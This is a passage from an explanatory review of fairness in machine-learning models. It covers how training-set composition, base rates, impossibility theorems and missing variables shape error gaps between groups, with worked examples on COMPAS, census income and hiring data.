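Here m is the number of people from that group in the training set and n is the total number from all groups. The constants σ, τ and δ can differ between groups, and the exponents p and q determine how quickly the errors fall. The first term reflects what the model can learn only from the group itself, and the second term reflects what it can learn from anyone. The floor, δ, is the error that remains however many people the developer adds.

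Suppose that income rises with schooling at the same rate in two groups, but from different starting levels. Records from both groups help to estimate the rate, but only a group's own records help to estimate its starting level. Rolf and colleagues showed that, in such a linear model, the error from the starting level is proportional to 1/m, while the error from the shared part shrinks as n grows.

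Now suppose the developer wants the lowest average error in a population where group A has a share γ_A and group B a share γ_B. With n fixed, the mix affects only the first term. At the best mix, giving one more place in the training set to A and one fewer to B no longer reduces the average. If both groups have the same exponent p, this happens when γσ²/m^(p+1) is equal for the two groups, which gives

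best share of A = (γ_A σ_A²)^k / [(γ_A σ_A²)^k + (γ_B σ_B²)^k], where k = 1/(p + 1)

If a minority makes up 10% of the population, σ is the same in both groups and p = 1, then k is one half, and each group's best share of the sample is proportional to the square root of its share of the population. The square roots of 0.1 and 0.9 are about 0.316 and 0.949, so the minority's best share is 0.316/1.265, or 25%, which is two and a half times its share of the population. The majority counts for nine times as much in the average, but a proportional sample already includes so many of its members that adding one more improves the model very little.

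The next table shows this calculation for a training set of 1,000 people with σ² = 10, a value invented for the example. It covers only the first term of the model.

| Minority share of training set | Minority error | Majority error | Gap | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 8.9 points | 2.0% |
| 25% | 4.0% | 1.3% | 2.7 points | 1.6% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0 points | 2.0% |

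Raising the minority's share of the sample from 10% to 25% lowers the average error and removes most of the gap. Sampling equal numbers from each group removes the rest, and the average error is then no higher than with the proportional sample. So under these assumptions, a developer who cares only about overall accuracy should still over-sample the minority, and one who cares about the gap can over-sample further with little loss of overall accuracy.

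Enlarging the dataset without changing its mix would also narrow the gap in the first term here. With 100,000 people, still 10% from the minority, that gap would be about 0.09 points. The number of people from the group is what matters, and raising the group's share is a way to reach that number on a limited budget. Neither approach changes δ, so if the minority's floor is 3 points higher than the majority's, that 3-point difference remains.

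The answer of 25% depends heavily on p. With p = 0.2, having ten times as many people reduces the first term by only 37%, and the best share for the same minority is about 14%. Values of p that low are common in real data.

### Fitting the model to five datasets

Rolf and colleagues fitted their model to five datasets, letting the exponents differ between groups. In the table, the exponent is p and the floor is δ. Error is the share of wrong predictions for CIFAR-4 and Adult, one minus the AUC for ISIC and Mooc, and the distance between the predicted and true ratings for Goodreads.

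| Dataset | What the model predicts | Groups | Exponent | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 | Whether the thing pictured moves by air or land | Animals / vehicles | 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.001 / 0.001 |
| ISIC | Whether a skin lesion is malignant | Aged 55 and over / under 55 | 0.20 / 0.13 | 0 / 0 |
| Goodreads | The rating, from 1 to 5, that goes with a book review | History / fantasy | 0.07 / 0.02 | 0.41 / 0 |
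| Mooc | Whether an online student earns a certificate | Secondary education or less / more | 0.14 / 0.07 | 0 / 0 |
| Adult | Whether income exceeds $50,000 | Women / men | 0.02 / 0.21 | 0 / 0.16 |

The floor estimates of zero are misleading. For women in Adult, the fit has no floor, but its exponent is 0.018, so ten times as many women would reduce the first term by only 4%. Over any realistic range of sizes, a term that falls this slowly looks the same as a floor. Rolf and colleagues give a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points for the women's floor. For fantasy reviews, the estimated floor is practically zero, but its standard deviation is 0.72 rating points. The fitted curves follow the broad trends in the data, but many combinations of parameters fit about equally well, and Rolf and colleagues warn against reading much into any one of them. The fits are therefore poor evidence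 about how much error would remain with unlimited data.

In the experiments behind the fits, Rolf and colleagues held the size of each training set constant and varied one group's share from 0 to 100%. The error for each group often changed considerably, but the average error across the population stayed nearly flat through the middle of the range. It rose steeply only when a group's share was very small, for example when animals made up less than 10% of CIFAR-4 or older patients less than 20% of ISIC. On the other three datasets, including Adult, a small share raised the average error less.

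A cheaper alternative to collecting data from more people in under-represented groups is to give more weight to those already in the dataset. Rolf and colleagues found that weighting helped most when a group's share of the data was tiny, but that it helped less than a well-chosen mix of groups would have. Weighting had little effect on the Adult dataset and made predictions on the Goodreads dataset worse.

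They also simulated a developer who uses a small pilot sample to plan a larger collection. From 2,500 reviews of each genre, they estimated which mix of genres would give the lowest error for the worse-served genre. The recommended mixes did better on this measure than equal or proportional mixes, without raising the average error. But the recommendations were unstable. Across ten pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre in a new set of 5,000 reviews ranged from 0.02% (one review) to 4% (200 reviews).

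Equal numbers from each group are a reasonable default, but not necessarily the best mix. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the accuracy of an idealized classifier for a very large number of mixes of four subgroups. Equal shares gave an accuracy of 92.1%, averaged over the subgroups. A tenth of the mixes reached at least 91.8%, and some of these were far from balanced. Hong and colleagues cite a face recognition experiment by Gwilliam and colleagues in which a racially balanced training set produced larger accuracy gaps between groups than another mix with the same overall accuracy.

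### Groups that do not respond to their share

In some tasks, the number of people from a group hardly matters. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained models to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, classify skin lesions and detect toxic comments. They retrained the last layer of each model on eleven datasets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They repeated this for many ways of dividing the data, such as by age, sex or the collection an image came from.

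The effect on a group's accuracy varied from zero to about 14 percentage points over the full range. The X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether its retraining data contained only older patients or none. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one collection if it had not been retrained on any of them.

Alloula and colleagues examined three usual reasons for adding people from a group: the group was rare in the original training data, the original model did badly on it, or it had a lopsided mix of outcomes. None was consistently related to how much the added data helped. For example, patients with support devices made up less than a fifth of the original X-ray data, but the model did no better on them when their share rose.

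Alloula and colleagues propose a different explanation, the latent separation hypothesis. A neural network converts each image or text into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the last layer makes a prediction from those numbers. If the representations of men and women with the same diagnosis overlap almost completely, a rule that works for men will also work for women, so the mix of men and women in the training data makes little difference. The network needs examples from both groups when their representations lie far apart.

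Alloula and colleagues measured the separation by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two groups' representations fall in the same region. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. They proved that if the distance between two groups, among people with the same true label, is at most ε, a change in the mix can change either group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. With ε = 0.02 and no change in overall accuracy, a group could gain or lose at most 4 percentage points.

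In a toy example, a network was trained to tell odd from even handwritten digits, which were coloured red or green. It had to distinguish the digits but could ignore their colour. The distance between high and low digits was 0.17, about twice the distance between red and green ones. Accuracy on high digits dropped sharply when the retraining data contained few of them, while accuracy on red digits barely depended on how many red ones it contained.

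The proof gives only an upper limit, so it does not imply that well-separated groups must benefit from a larger share. The evidence that they do is a correlation, which appeared in all three real datasets and also when Alloula and colleagues trained whole networks from scratch. They tried to test whether the relationship is causal by training a network to keep its representations closer together. The separation fell by about 13% and the sensitivity to the mix also fell, but that sensitivity had been very small to start with.

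Alloula and colleagues ran X-ray experiments with two large pretrained models. Balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing it by type of image raised average accuracy within groups by 2 to 3 points. They also cite a 2023 study by Weng and colleagues and a 2025 study by Čevora and colleagues on outlining abdominal organs in scans. In some cases in those studies, results for women stayed the same or got worse as the share of images from women rose.

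All these experiments swapped members of one group for members of another and kept the total constant. Adding people from a group without removing others could still help that group, because it would benefit from the larger total. Alloula and colleagues also warn that people could use their finding as an excuse not to collect data on marginalized groups. The groups they compared were broad, and a model that is insensitive to the share of "non-white" patients might still need more patients from a particular ethnic group.

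More representative data can also increase unfairness. Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, simulated assembling datasets from several sites, such as hospitals. Datasets that more closely matched the population's mix of groups often produced less fair classifiers. Over-sampling an under-represented group sometimes increased the bias against it. Strategies that chose people to make the classifier fairer often took more of them from the majority.

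### Detecting depression from tweets

*Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) shows how a gap can persist even when groups are equal in number, and gives some clues about why. Aguirre and colleagues trained models to identify Twitter users who had said publicly that they had been diagnosed with depression. They used two datasets, one of 950 users and one of 2,800, and half the users in each had such a diagnosis. There were so few Black, Asian and Hispanic users that they were combined into one group, people of colour.

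Models were trained on the smaller dataset with equal numbers of users from each group, and that number was increased step by step. Results improved for every group, but errors remained higher for people of colour than for white users. Once the training set included all the available people of colour, adding more white users still improved results for people of colour, so some of what the models learned from white users carried over.

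They compared different mixes on the larger dataset. The scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of flagged users who are depressed with the share of depressed users the model flags.

| Training set | White women | Women of colour | White men | Men of colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available users | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Mix matched to depression rates in a national survey | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
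| Equal numbers | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

When the training data had equal numbers from each group, the gap between white men and men of colour fell from 0.38 to 0.20, mostly because results for white men got worse. The score for men of colour rose by 0.03, about the size of its margin of error. Aguirre and colleagues balanced the groups by leaving out most of the data from the larger ones, so the model had less to learn from. Collecting data from more men of colour might have avoided that loss, but their experiment could not test this.

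The variables may also carry less information about some groups. Earlier research found that depressed people use words such as "I" and "we" more often. Aguirre and colleagues saw no such difference among people of colour in the smaller dataset or among men of colour in the larger one. If the words that the model counts are weaker signs of depression in a group, adding more users from that group will not make those words more informative.

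The labels are also uncertain. Some users in the comparison group probably had depression but never mentioned it on Twitter, and willingness to mention it may vary between cultures. Aguirre and colleagues also inferred each user's race from the wording of the tweets. The software they used was 82% accurate in tests, but they kept only the users with the highest-confidence predictions. Because the groups are small and the labels noisy, the study is better evidence that the number of users in each group is not the whole explanation than it is for any particular alternative.

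### Whether recognition tasks have a floor

Ding and colleagues expected that enough data would nearly eliminate errors in recognition tasks, but not in predicting life outcomes such as income. On this view, a developer can close any gap between groups in a recognition task by adding people to the dataset and using a sufficiently flexible model.

Some of the evidence fits this view. Microsoft's largest gap on the parliamentary portraits fell from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points in just over a year. Rolf and colleagues' fits gave an estimated error floor of 0.1% for telling air from land in pictures, compared with 16% for predicting men's incomes. Income is harder to predict because a row in a census table usually doesn't contain enough information to determine it, whereas a picture of a horse shows the answer.

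Many recognition tasks are less clear-cut than recognising horses. The services in *Gender Shades* returned either "male" or "female", and the companies did not document whether this meant sex or gender identity. Buolamwini and Gebru assigned the correct answers from names, titles and appearance, and they note that two categories do not adequately cover transgender people. If two reasonable labellers would disagree about a photograph, or about whether a comment is toxic, no model's output can match both labels. When disputed cases are more common in one group than in another, the resulting gap does not shrink as the dataset grows.

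Photographs can also lack the detail needed to tell people apart. NIST attributes false matches in face recognition mainly to anatomical similarity between people, with identical twins as the extreme case, and finds them even in pristine images. More training data can teach a model to use finer differences between faces, but only those that the camera recorded. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin. Bad exposure loses detail, so better-lit photographs would reduce the lowest achievable error rate for darker-skinned people in a way that adding more badly lit ones would not.

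Gaps between groups in predicting life outcomes can sometimes be reduced, even though some error is unavoidable. Borza and colleagues describe the Framingham Heart Study, which began in 1948 and produced a widely used score for the risk of heart disease. Nearly all the original participants were white, and the score turned out to be inaccurate for other populations. Researchers later kept the same risk factors but recalculated their weights using data from racially diverse groups of patients, and the predictions became about equally good across races. The difference between groups had come largely from who was in the original study.

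## Why a gap can remain with unlimited data

Unlike the gap in the Framingham score, some gaps remain even when the data covers every group completely and adding more people would not improve the model. An invented example with no sampling error shows why.

### An example without sampling error

An employer wants to predict which applicants would do well in a job. The only variable is a qualification, which is either high or low. In both groups A and B, 70% of applicants with a high qualification would do well, compared with 20% of those with a low one. The groups differ only in the share of applicants with a high qualification, which is 60% in group A and 30% in group B.

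The most accurate rule is to predict success for everyone with a high qualification and for nobody else. Knowing an applicant's group could not make the rule more accurate, because the 70% and 20% rates are the same in both groups. The table shows the results for 1,000 applicants from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High qualification (model predicts success) | 600 | 300 |
| High qualification and would do well | 420 | 210 |
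| Low qualification (model predicts failure) | 400 | 700 |
| Low qualification and would do well | 80 | 140 |
| Base rate | 50% | 35% |
| TPR | 420 of 500, or 84% | 210 of 350, or 60% |
| FPR | 180 of 500, or 36% | 90 of 650, or 14% |
| Accuracy | 74% | 77% |

No model using only this variable could be more accurate, and this one treats people with equal records equally, but its TPR is 24 percentage points lower in group B. The model misses everyone who would do well despite a low qualification. They make up 16% of the good performers in group A (80 of 500) but 40% of those in group B (140 of 350). Accuracy is higher in group B because more people there have a low qualification, and the model is right about 80% of people with a low qualification but only 70% of those with a high one.

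A real employer would estimate the 70% and the 20% from a sample. The rule would change only if the first estimate fell below 50% or the second rose above it, which is very unlikely once the sample has 100 people at each level. A few hundred records are therefore enough to find the best rule, and a few million would produce the same rule and the same gap. In the formula of Rolf and colleagues, the floor δ would be 26% for group A and 23% for group B.

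The gap does depend on how many people have the high qualification. If their share of a group is q, then

TPR = 0.7q / (0.7q + 0.2(1 − q))

If group B's share rose from 30% to 45%, its TPR would rise from 60% to 74% under the same rule. At a share of 60%, its TPR would be 84% and the gap would disappear.

### Where unequal qualifications come from

In real data, a difference like the one between 60% and 30% has historical causes, which in the United States include mortgage lending and locally funded schools. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) draws on research about American schools, including a 2019 report by EdBuild, an organization that studied school funding. Green concludes that Black and white students receive drastically different educational opportunities, and that white students achieve better results on average because of education policies shaped by racial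 hierarchy.

Employers can turn a difference in schooling into a difference in work by requiring a qualification. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes the case of the Duke Power Company, which began requiring a high school diploma for promotion in 1955. The rule drastically reduced the number of eligible Black employees. In 1971 the US Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and ruled the policy illegal, regardless of the company's motives. If the diploma had been necessary for the job, the same disparity would have been legal. The invented example is of this second kind, because the qualification does predict performance.

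Employers' prejudice can add to the difference. Kuhlman and colleagues cite several studies in which biased hiring showed no sign of decline despite equal-opportunity policies. When one employer unfairly rejects someone, that person also has less experience to show the next employer.

A larger survey of the same society would measure such differences more precisely but would not reduce them, so the large TPR gaps in both the 1994 and 2018 census data are unsurprising.

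### The base-rate identity

The gap in the example follows from a general relation between error rates and base rates, which Chouldechova derived in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. The relation also involves the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive predictions that are right. In the example, the PPV is 70% in both groups.

Take a group of n people with base rate p. The number of true positives is TPR × p × n, and the number of false positives is FPR × (1 − p) × n. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Therefore

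FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

and, after rearranging,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

This gives 1 × 0.43 × 0.84 = 0.36 for group A and 0.54 × 0.43 × 0.60 = 0.14 for group B, as in the table.

If a positive prediction is equally reliable in two groups, the middle factor is the same for both. The ratio of FPR to TPR then depends only on the base rate. As long as the model makes any false positives, two groups with different base rates cannot have both the same TPR and the same FPR, however many records the model is trained on.

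Chouldechova applied the identity to 6,150 defendants in the COMPAS data. Within two years, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, so the first factor, p/(1 − p), is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. At any cut-off where the scores have equal PPV for both groups, the ratio of FPR to TPR must therefore be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the two groups had roughly equal PPV at cut-offs of 4 and above.

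This explains much of the dispute over COMPAS. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that the label was equally reliable for both races, and both statements were correct. Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off of 4 was too low and preferred 7, but Chouldechova found considerable differences in error rates at 7 too.

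### The impossibility theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that give probabilities. Their model already assumes unlimited data, because whoever assigns the scores knows the true share of people with the outcome for every possible record. They asked when a set of scores can meet three conditions:

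- The scores are calibrated in each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

According to the theorem, this is possible only if the groups have equal base rates or the records allow perfect prediction.

A short calculation explains why. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. In a calibrated group, the average score of all members equals the base rate, so

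p·x + (1 − p)·y = p, and hence y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)

If two groups have different outcome rates and the scores are calibrated in each, the groups can have the same average score among people with the outcome and the same average among people without it only if everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. In the job example, where the calibrated scores are 0.7 and 0.2, people who would do well have an average score of 0.62 in group A and 0.50 in group B. People who would not do well have an average of 0.38 in group A and 0.27 in group B.

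The two exceptions offer little practical help. Perfect prediction requires that people with identical records always have the same outcome, and adding more people to the dataset cannot make that true. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, but Kleinberg and colleagues' example gives everybody the same score, which would be useless for choosing between applicants. More informative scores may violate the conditions even when base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so a human judge who estimates probabilities faces the same conflict.

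### Whether the gap is evidence of discrimination

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that differences in error rates are poor evidence of discrimination. They start from the decision that a model supports, such as whom a judge should detain before trial. If detaining someone has a cost c and preventing a violent crime has a benefit b, detention is worthwhile when the defendant's risk of committing such a crime exceeds c/b. If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the threshold is 25%. A single threshold holds every defendant to the same standard, and it gives the best decision in each case if the costs and benefits are the same for everyone.

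Such a rule produces unequal error rates whenever the groups' risks have different distributions. Discrimination would appear at the margin, as a lower threshold for one group, but a false positive rate also counts people far from the threshold. Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. A common test for bias compares how often decisions about each group turn out to be right, for example how often minority and white borrowers repay their loans. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) studied 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that differences in risk can make this test misleading in practice. They developed an alternative that estimates the thresholds themselves.

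Corbett-Davies and Goel used the COMPAS data to test the idea that a higher false positive rate means a model has worse information about a group. In these records, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were later arrested for a violent offence. Their model ranked defendants about equally well within each group. When a defendant with such an arrest was paired with one without, the first had the higher score in 76% of pairs of Black defendants and 75% of pairs of white defendants. With a threshold of 25% for both groups, the false positive rate was still much higher for Black defendants.

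They then deliberately made the scores for Black defendants less accurate, by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving all of them the average score. The two FPRs became equal when only 57% of the pairs of Black defendants were in the right order, little better than the 50% expected by chance. A developer could close this gap by discarding information, but the Black defendants whom the court detained would then no longer be the riskiest ones.

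Separate thresholds would also equalize the FPRs, but Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that the threshold for detention would have to be 17% risk for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. Courts would then detain some white defendants at fairly low risk and release some Black defendants at higher risk. They argue that these releases could harm Black communities, since most victims of violent crime know the offender.

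In a later version of the paper with the same title, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) add a medical example, estimating diabetes risk from a national health survey of about 15,000 adults. In the survey, 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans had the disease. If doctors screen everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they test 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, and the false positive rates are 79% and 67%. To test 75% of each group, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans would then miss a useful blood test, and some white Americans would take one they did not need. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that for almost every set of risk distributions, the best policy violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates.

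The diabetes example is convincing partly because a false positive leads only to a blood test, whereas in court it can deprive someone of their freedom. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives the longest permitted sentence to people with a high-risk label and the shortest to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between two groups is then the FPR gap times the difference between the longest and shortest sentences. If the gap is 20 percentage points and the sentences are 2 and 12 months, people in the higher-FPR group who would not reoffend spend an average of two months longer in prison than their counterparts in the other group. This is true whether the gap comes from a biased threshold or from different base rates.

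Green's objection goes further because it applies even to a model without errors. A perfect risk assessment would have a TPR of 100% and an FPR of zero in both groups. At the reoffending rates in the COMPAS data, it would still label 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants as high risk, and courts that followed it would jail Black defendants more often. In Green's view, this would punish Black communities for conditions that discrimination created, while looking fair. On this account, the model would also help to extend those conditions, because detention can make them worse. Green cites a 2018 study by Dobbie and colleagues as finding that pretrial detention makes conviction more likely and reduces later employment.

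### What divides the two sides

Both sides accept the arithmetic and agree on much of the history. Corbett-Davies and Goel write that differences in recidivism rates are "themselves a product of past social and economic discrimination". But they think it is misleading to call a model or its training data unfair for accurately identifying an existing pattern. They think policymakers may try to reduce the difference between groups, but that altering the risk scores is the wrong way to do it.

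Corbett-Davies and Goel disagree with Green mainly about what has to be fair. They judge the decision itself, by whether it applies the same standard to everyone and brings the best results given people's present risks. Green judges the whole arrangement, including the schools before the decision and the jail after it. Philosophers and lawyers call these ideals formal equality, which treats like cases alike, and substantive equality, which aims to remove the conditions that keep one group below another. Measuring a model's errors could not settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

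Evidence could settle more of the disagreement about consequences. A single threshold is best for everyone only if a decision harms each person equally and has little effect on others. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves acknowledge that detaining Black defendants might do more social harm than detaining white ones, and that a bank might spread wealth more evenly over the years by applying looser lending criteria to some groups. If detention lowers employment throughout a neighbourhood, a single threshold may be a poor policy even by their own standard.

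*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) draws a related distinction between treating parity as a principle to obey and treating it as a rule of thumb that usually leads to good results. Someone who takes the second view would drop parity where it burdens the people it is supposed to help, as in the diabetes example.

Other work traces the dispute to assumptions about what the data measures. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) distinguishes the trait a decision-maker cares about, which nobody can observe directly, from the recorded trait. Under its "what you see is what you get" assumption, the two are essentially the same. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) defines the opposite assumption, "we're all equal", as the view that the groups are identical in the underlying trait, whatever the records contain. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual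 and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that these assumptions matter more than the choice between individual and group fairness.

In the job example, someone who believes the groups are equal could accept every number in the table while holding that both groups have the same potential and that members of group B found it harder to get the qualification. But differing assumptions about the data explain only part of the dispute. Green accepts that the difference in reoffending is not due only to biased arrests, and still objects to detaining people because of that difference.

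### Closing a gap without more data

A TPR gap can be removed, and the identity and the theorem describe what someone has to give up to do so. The employer in the example could equalize the TPRs by rejecting 29% of the highly qualified applicants in group A at random, which would lower that group's TPR to 60%. With groups of equal size, overall accuracy would fall from 75.5% to 72.1%. No other method of equalizing the TPRs loses less accuracy, but this one does nothing for group B, and the FPRs would still differ, at 26% in group A and 14% in group B. The employer could instead raise group B's TPR to 84% by accepting 60% of its applicants with a low qualification. Most of them would do badly in the job, and overall accuracy would fall to 62.9%.

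Demographic parity lowered accuracy modestly on the census income task. Ding and colleagues compared two of the adjustments they had also tried on the 1994 data. One sets separate decision thresholds for white and Black people, and the other re-encodes the data so that it reveals less about race. The gap in the table is the share of white people the model predicts to have a high income minus the same share for Black people.

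| | Accuracy, national model | Gap, national model | Accuracy, state models | Gap, state models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| Separate thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |
| Re-encoded data | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |

The choice of method greatly affected how much of the gap remained, even on the same records. Separate thresholds removed almost the whole gap in the national model but added about 25 wrong predictions per 1,000 people. Re-encoding the data reduced accuracy more and left most of the gap.

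The accuracy lost by using separate thresholds also varied by state, from less than one point to close to five. Thresholds that produced parity in one state often did not in another, but thresholds set on national data from 2014 still produced parity in 2018.

Equal predictions do not make incomes equal, and they do not equalize every other measure. Separate thresholds also require the decision-maker to use each person's race. Green notes that US law would often forbid openly setting a different risk threshold for Black defendants.

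Green prefers to change what happens before and after a decision. In college admissions, reform before the decision would distribute school resources more equally, so that fewer Black applicants arrive with weaker records. In the job example, a reform of this kind would raise group B's 30% and narrow the TPR gap without treating equally qualified people differently. Reform after the admissions decision would create more ways to live comfortably without a degree, which would leave the gap as it is but make a rejection less harmful.

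### Limits set by the data and errors added by the model

Ding and colleagues conjecture that, on their datasets, no method can narrow the gap while losing less accuracy than setting a separate threshold for each group. They believe tree models come close to the best possible accuracy on these datasets. If they are right, an earlier theorem by Hardt, Price and Srebro implies that adjusting the thresholds of such a model is optimal.

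In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) developed a way to measure how much a model can still improve. They ask how accurate any model could be, with unlimited data and computing power, if the gap between groups must stay below a given size. They plot this maximum accuracy against the permitted gap and call the curve the fairness Pareto frontier. In the job example, the frontier for the TPR gap runs from 75.5% accuracy with a 24-point gap to 72.1% with no gap.

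The frontier measures what Wang and colleagues call aleatoric discrimination, which is inherent in the distribution of the data. They call the discrimination added by the developer's choices epistemic, and measure it by how far a model falls short of the frontier. In the job example, a model with no TPR gap and an accuracy of 68% would fall about 4 points short. A better method could recover those 4 points, but no method could reach 75.5% without a TPR gap.

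Nobody can test every possible model, so Wang and colleagues calculated an upper bound for the frontier. They represented each model as a table of how often people in each group, with each true outcome, receive each prediction. Only some of these tables are achievable with the available variables. To exclude the others, Wang and colleagues used results that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s, adding one constraint at a time. Without these constraints, the bound was useless because it was close to 100% accuracy at every permitted gap.

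Wang and colleagues compared five existing fairness methods with the upper bound on Adult, COMPAS and two other datasets, using equalized odds as the measure of fairness. The two most advanced methods came very close to the bound on Adult and COMPAS when they started from a good model. The real frontier must lie between what a method achieves and the upper bound, so the bound was also tight in these cases. Wang and colleagues cite a survey that had counted nearly 400 fairness methods by 2022, and they conclude that inventing more of them for these datasets will bring diminishing returns.

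Their experiments treated each dataset as if it were the whole population, training and testing on the same records. This removed sampling error, which suits a question about unlimited data. But the experiments did not measure how close the methods would come to the frontier on new people after training on a small sample.

The part of a gap that is inherent in the data can come from incomplete records rather than social inequality, and completing the records can reduce it. Wang and colleagues erased entries at random and filled each blank with the most common value for that variable. They always erased 10% of entries for men in Adult and white defendants in COMPAS, but 10%, 50% or 70% for women and Black defendants. As the difference grew, the frontier fell and the fairness method they tested became less accurate. Adding more people with equally incomplete records would not have raised the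 frontier, but restoring the erased values would have.

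## Collecting more variables about each person

Restoring erased entries or adding a previously unrecorded variable gives a model more information about each person. Either can matter a great deal when existing records predict the outcome better for one group than for another.

A hypothetical lender has applicants from two groups, and half of each group would repay a loan. The lender's credit score correctly predicts repayment or default for 90% of applicants with a long credit history and 60% of those with a short one. In group A, 80% of applicants have a long history, compared with 40% in group B. The score is therefore wrong for 16% of group A (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40%) and 28% of group B (0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 40%).

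If the score already makes the best possible use of the files, these errors are irreducible. Because the base rates are equal, the 12-point gap comes entirely from differences in how informative the files are, unlike the gap in the job example. Adding a million applicants with the same mix of files would not change the gap, but adding a new variable that made the score 90% accurate for everyone, perhaps a record of rent payments, would remove it.

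### Proposition 1

Chen and colleagues proved a general version of this point. They split each group's average error into noise (irreducible error), bias (error from a model that cannot fit the true pattern) and variance (error that depends on which sample the model was trained on). They showed that if the noise differs between two groups, a model can have an expected error gap of zero only if it uses additional information or has more bias or variance than the best possible model (Proposition 1).

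The proof takes two lines. If the groups have equal errors, then N₀ + B₀ + V₀ = N₁ + B₁ + V₁, and so

N₁ − N₀ = (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)

The best possible model has no bias or variance, so the right-hand side is zero, but the left-hand side is not, because the noise differs.

With its current records, the lender could equalize the errors only by making 12 more mistakes per 100 applicants in group A. Chen and colleagues observe that most fairness methods make this kind of tradeoff. They consider it justified only when the model is already close to the best possible one and nobody can measure more variables.

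Irreducible error is hard to estimate on real data. For the UCI Adult income task, Chen and colleagues estimated it at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women using one method, and at 0.1% to 4% for men and 0.1% to 2.7% for women using another. The two methods' ranges do not overlap for either group, so such figures are rough.

The estimates consistently indicate that men's incomes are probably harder to predict, but the model that Chen and colleagues trained on this task missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men. Women can have the lower overall error and still fare worse on this measure because so few of them are high earners.

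### Finding where variables are missing

Chen and colleagues decide which variables to add by dividing people into clusters and comparing the groups' error rates within each cluster. In clusters where the rates differ widely, the existing variables may fail to tell people apart.

In the Adult dataset, clustering people by one variable at a time gave the clearest result for occupation. Among executives and managers, who made up 12% of the sample, the model wrongly predicted a low income for 41.2% of high-income women and 15.7% of high-income men. In all other occupations, these false negative rates were much closer, at 54.3% for women and 46.1% for men.

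Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables explain more of the variation in managers' pay for men than for women. "Manager" can cover someone who runs a small shop and someone who runs a bank's trading floor, so finer job categories could reduce the gap if women and men hold different kinds of managerial job. They did not test this. Different base rates among male and female managers could also produce such a gap, as in the job example. The cluster is also small, with fewer than 800 people in a test set of the size they used.

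They applied the same idea to 25,879 intensive care patients, predicting hospital deaths from staff notes from the first 48 hours. The clusters were topics that an algorithm found in the notes. Across five ethnic groups, the error rate ranged from 12% to 30% for cancer patients and from 5% to 20% for heart patients. Some of these groups were very small, so adding patients might narrow the differences as well as adding variables would. Clusters with large differences show where to look for useful variables, and a pilot study can then test whether a proposed variable helps before anyone pays to collect it for everybody.

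### Similar records with different outcomes

Adding rows can even make a dataset look less predictable. *Data-IQ* (Seedat, Bica and colleagues, 2022) sorted medical records by how a model's predictions for them changed during training. A record is "easy" if the model becomes confident of the true outcome, "hard" if it becomes confident of the wrong one, and "ambiguous" if it stays unsure. Ambiguous records tend to be similar to each other but have different outcomes.

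This label is based on the average of P(1 − P) over the stages of training, where P is the probability the model gives to the true outcome. The average is highest, at 0.25, when P stays at one half. P may still be one half after the model has learned all the information the variables contain about a patient.

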